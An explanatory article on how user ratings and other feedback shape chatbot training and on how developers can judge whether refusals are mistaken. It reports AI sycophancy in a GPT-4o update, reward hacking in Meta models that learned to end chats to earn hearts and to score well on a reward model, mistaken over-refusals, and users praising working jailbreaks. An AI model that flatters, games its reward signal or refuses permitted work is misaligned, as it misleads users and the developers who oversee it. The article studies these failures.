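Once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, training rewards the flattering reply more than the honest one, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher. The same calculation would apply if the honest reply were a correct refusal and the flattering one a harmful answer.

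OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company published no weights and described no version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

### Which tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of its skills and behavior. The results generally looked good, but none of the automated tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

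Only some of the expert testers, OpenAI staff who chat with each new model before launch, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and they didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to their impressions.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a count of them, even if it has become worse in other ways. A model that had learned to grant requests it should refuse would pass the same test, because the people making those requests would be pleased.

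The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the older model, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the failure.

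OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let some volunteers try new models early, and announce even subtle updates. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its most useful promise was to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B test looks good, because testers' doubts could then help stop a launch. OpenAI still uses ratings and considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. But when a user gives a refusal a thumbs-down, the problem may have been the request rather than the model's response.

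### What Meta learned from heart reactions

Meta ran an experiment that isolates the effect of user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the heart emoji that people can add to replies from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one.

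The reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores because users rarely react positively to being refused. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this barely reduced the bias. They left the data largely unfiltered and used a separate safety score to counteract it. The bias is the most direct evidence that learning from user reactions can work against valid refusals, though Zheng and colleagues' tests showed that not every reward model has it.

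The researchers then trained three versions of one model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Goodbyes became more common because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. The 28% gain was also small in absolute terms, from 1 reply in 1,000 getting a heart to about 1.28.

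Another team at Meta gave user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so it relied mainly on trained reviewers, who compared replies and marked mistaken refusals. It used predictions of whether a user would press thumbs-up or keep talking only to help choose training examples.

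That didn't fully protect the team. Its reward model scored version 12 above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When version 12 went live, users who chatted with the characters did so 2.9% less than before. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model instead of satisfying users.

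### What users say in their next message

A user's next message might show what was wrong with a reply, which a button press doesn't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labeled every follow-up message in 109 public conversations and found that more than half of the follow-ups late in long conversations contained feedback, most of it negative.

Users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request, and some praised it to encourage a jailbreak that was already working. Training on this praise would reward failures of the developer's own safeguards, much as training on arena votes would.

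The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite replies that had drawn complaints, using either the complaint or the original request alone. They then trained smaller models on the rewrites. One small model, trained on rewrites from WildChat conversations, scored 6.86 out of 10 on a test of short questions when the rewrites used complaints and 6.38 when they did not. On a test of longer, harder questions, it scored lower with the complaint-based rewrites (23.4) than with the others (28.0).

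Finding the feedback was also difficult. In whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the feedback that people had marked. The larger analysis relied on this method, which weakens its findings about refusals.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback was useful and the scoring was at fault. They had two models revise 1,000 real replies that had drawn negative feedback, both with and without that feedback. The larger model addressed the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

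They then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other revision hadn't. An AI judge preferred the fixed reply in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If AI judges miss such improvements, earlier studies may have underestimated how much feedback helps. But a second AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts matched human ones only slightly better than chance. The evidence is stronger for a separate set of replies in which the researchers had planted errors. On those, the second judge's verdicts matched human ones well, and feedback again helped both models.

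The planted errors also show how much more a complaint helps when it includes an explanation. The smaller model fixed 49% of a sample of them unaided, 60% when told only that the reply was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down does, and 81% when told how to fix the error.

These gains may not carry over to refusals. The errors were planted, so complaints about them were always right, but a complaint about a refusal may come from someone the chatbot was right to refuse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered out about half of the real feedback because it reflected one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Similarly, "It's for my novel" may justify answering one novelist but not everyone who types her original request.

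### Harmful replies that users liked

People may approve of a reply that is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for what it calls disempowerment in conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to hand over their moral judgments, or have them act against their own values. For example, a user might come away convinced of a conspiracy, or send an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote.

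Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk that the user would form false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 that they would hand over moral judgments, and 1 in 6,000 that they would act against their values. In tests, the model's ratings were within one step of human labels on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

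When a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, approval fell below average if users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgments, often because they had come back to express regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, would therefore catch some of these harms but miss those that users never recognize.

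A refusal, by contrast, can annoy users at first and seem right to them later. Someone who asks for a furious message to an ex and is refused may press thumbs-down at once and be grateful a week later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

The study can't show that users liked the harmful part, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic adds that people who rate may differ from other users and probably pick out unusually good or bad conversations. Also, as models make fewer basic errors, complaints about those errors decline and other ratings make up a larger share of the total. A developer could therefore see refusals rise as a share of its complaints even if its models refused no more often than before.

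Training doesn't have to copy users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make such answers much more or less common. That is better than the increase raw approval would suggest, but it offers little protection against such answers.

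### What a count of complaints hides

Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 requests, 300 of them by mistake. If users press thumbs-down on 5% of the mistaken refusals and 5% of the justified ones, the developer gets 50 complaints, 15 of them about mistakes. That is 30%, the same share as among all the refusals, so reading the complaints is no better for finding mistakes than reading refusals at random.

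Now suppose wrongly refused users complain twice as often, at 10%. They send 30 complaints and the others still send 35, so 46% of complaints (30 of 65) concern mistaken refusals. The complaints now help the developer find mistakes, but they overstate how common mistakes are. The developer can't calculate the true rate of 30% from that 46% without knowing how much more likely wrongly refused users are to complain. The same 46% would mean that 46% of all refusals were mistaken if both groups were equally likely to complain, but only about 18% if wrongly refused users were four times as likely.

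Many users don't press a rating button. Suppose 120 of the 300 wrongly refused users rephrase and get their answer, and 100 leave. Of the 700 rightly refused users, 70 rephrase successfully and 210 leave. Only the remaining users might complain, at the same rates as before.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase successfully, logged as satisfied | 120 | 70 | 190 |
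| Leave, no reaction logged | 100 | 210 | 310 |
| Remain | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Press thumbs-down | 8 | 21 | 29 |

The developer's records now show 190 satisfied users and 29 complaints. Of the 300 people it wrongly refused, 292 never told the developer. The other 8 account for 28% of the complaints, slightly less than the true share of mistaken refusals, although the wrongly refused users who remain are still twice as likely to complain.

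For 120 of the 190, the second reply corrected a mistake. The other 70 got something the chatbot had been right to withhold, so training on their satisfaction would teach the model to give in sooner.

### Comparing the signals

A developer has several other ways to find out whether its refusals are right, and each misses different people.

| Signal | What it reveals | Who is missing | How someone could game it |
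|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Which replies displeased users | People who don't rate, or who want privacy | A group votes down every refusal |
| Rephrasing after a refusal | Which refusals people contest, and what context they add | People who give up at once | Users invent an innocent purpose |
| Appeals | The user's argument against the refusal | People with no appeal route or no time | Users copy a successful appeal from a forum |
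| Departures | Whether refusals come before people leave | People who take only the refused task elsewhere | The developer makes leaving harder |
| Expert audits of sampled refusals | How often refusals break the developer's own policy | People whose soft refusals nobody logged | The developer picks easy cases or lenient reviewers |
| Interviews with people who left | Why they left and what they use now | People who won't talk, including many with harmful aims | Interviewees hide their purpose, or the company picks friendly ones |

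Ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they probably undercount the refusals that users find most sensitive. On Claude's website, pressing either rating button sends Anthropic the full text of the conversation, so a person who has just been refused advice about sex or drugs has a good reason not to rate the response.

In the invented example, rephrasing is the best place to find mistaken refusals, since 120 of the 190 successful attempts (63%) followed one. Rephrasing also shows what changed the model's answer, such as the novelist's explanation that her scene is fiction. But some second attempts succeed by luck, and if a developer always accepted the explanations that worked, users would soon copy them on forums. The developer should have someone review these conversations before training on them.

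Unlike a rating, an appeal gives the developer the user's reasons. The planted-error tests suggest that these reasons are very useful, but few companies let users appeal a single refusal. Appeals also favor people who write well and have time to wait.

Users' departures are hard to connect to refusals, because someone refused twice in 200 requests will probably stay. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down a person gave on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 7% lower. This is a correlation, and it covers every kind of bad reply. To isolate the effect of refusals, a developer could relax one low-risk restriction for a random group of users and see whether more of them came back. Even then, a higher return rate wouldn't prove that the restriction was wrong, since people also return to a chatbot that flatters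 them.

**Audits** are the only signal in the table that can estimate the overall rate of mistaken refusals. If experts judged 200 refusals picked at random from the 1,000, they would probably find between 24% and 36% mistaken (the true rate is 30%). The developer could then have them read more of the refusals that drew complaints or rephrasing, where mistakes are easier to find, as long as it left those out of the estimate. The experts would still see only what the user typed, so they couldn't always tell the novelist from someone with a cover story. And if they judge by the company's policy, they won't notice when the policy is too strict, which was the main complaint of the creative users on Reddit.

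Outsiders could make audits harder to game. Anthropic has let three research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations, using the privacy-preserving tool its own teams use. An institution with this access could choose which refusals to study and publish a rate the company didn't pick.

Interviews can reach people who have moved to a private model, where the developer has no logs. They are slow, and a few dozen can't show how common a workaround is. They work better if an independent survey firm finds the participants, because a company that recruits from its own customers will mostly hear from people who stayed. The interviewer can ask to see the original request and what the person tried next, and ask which service finally answered. A reviewer can then check whether the first refusal was a mistake.
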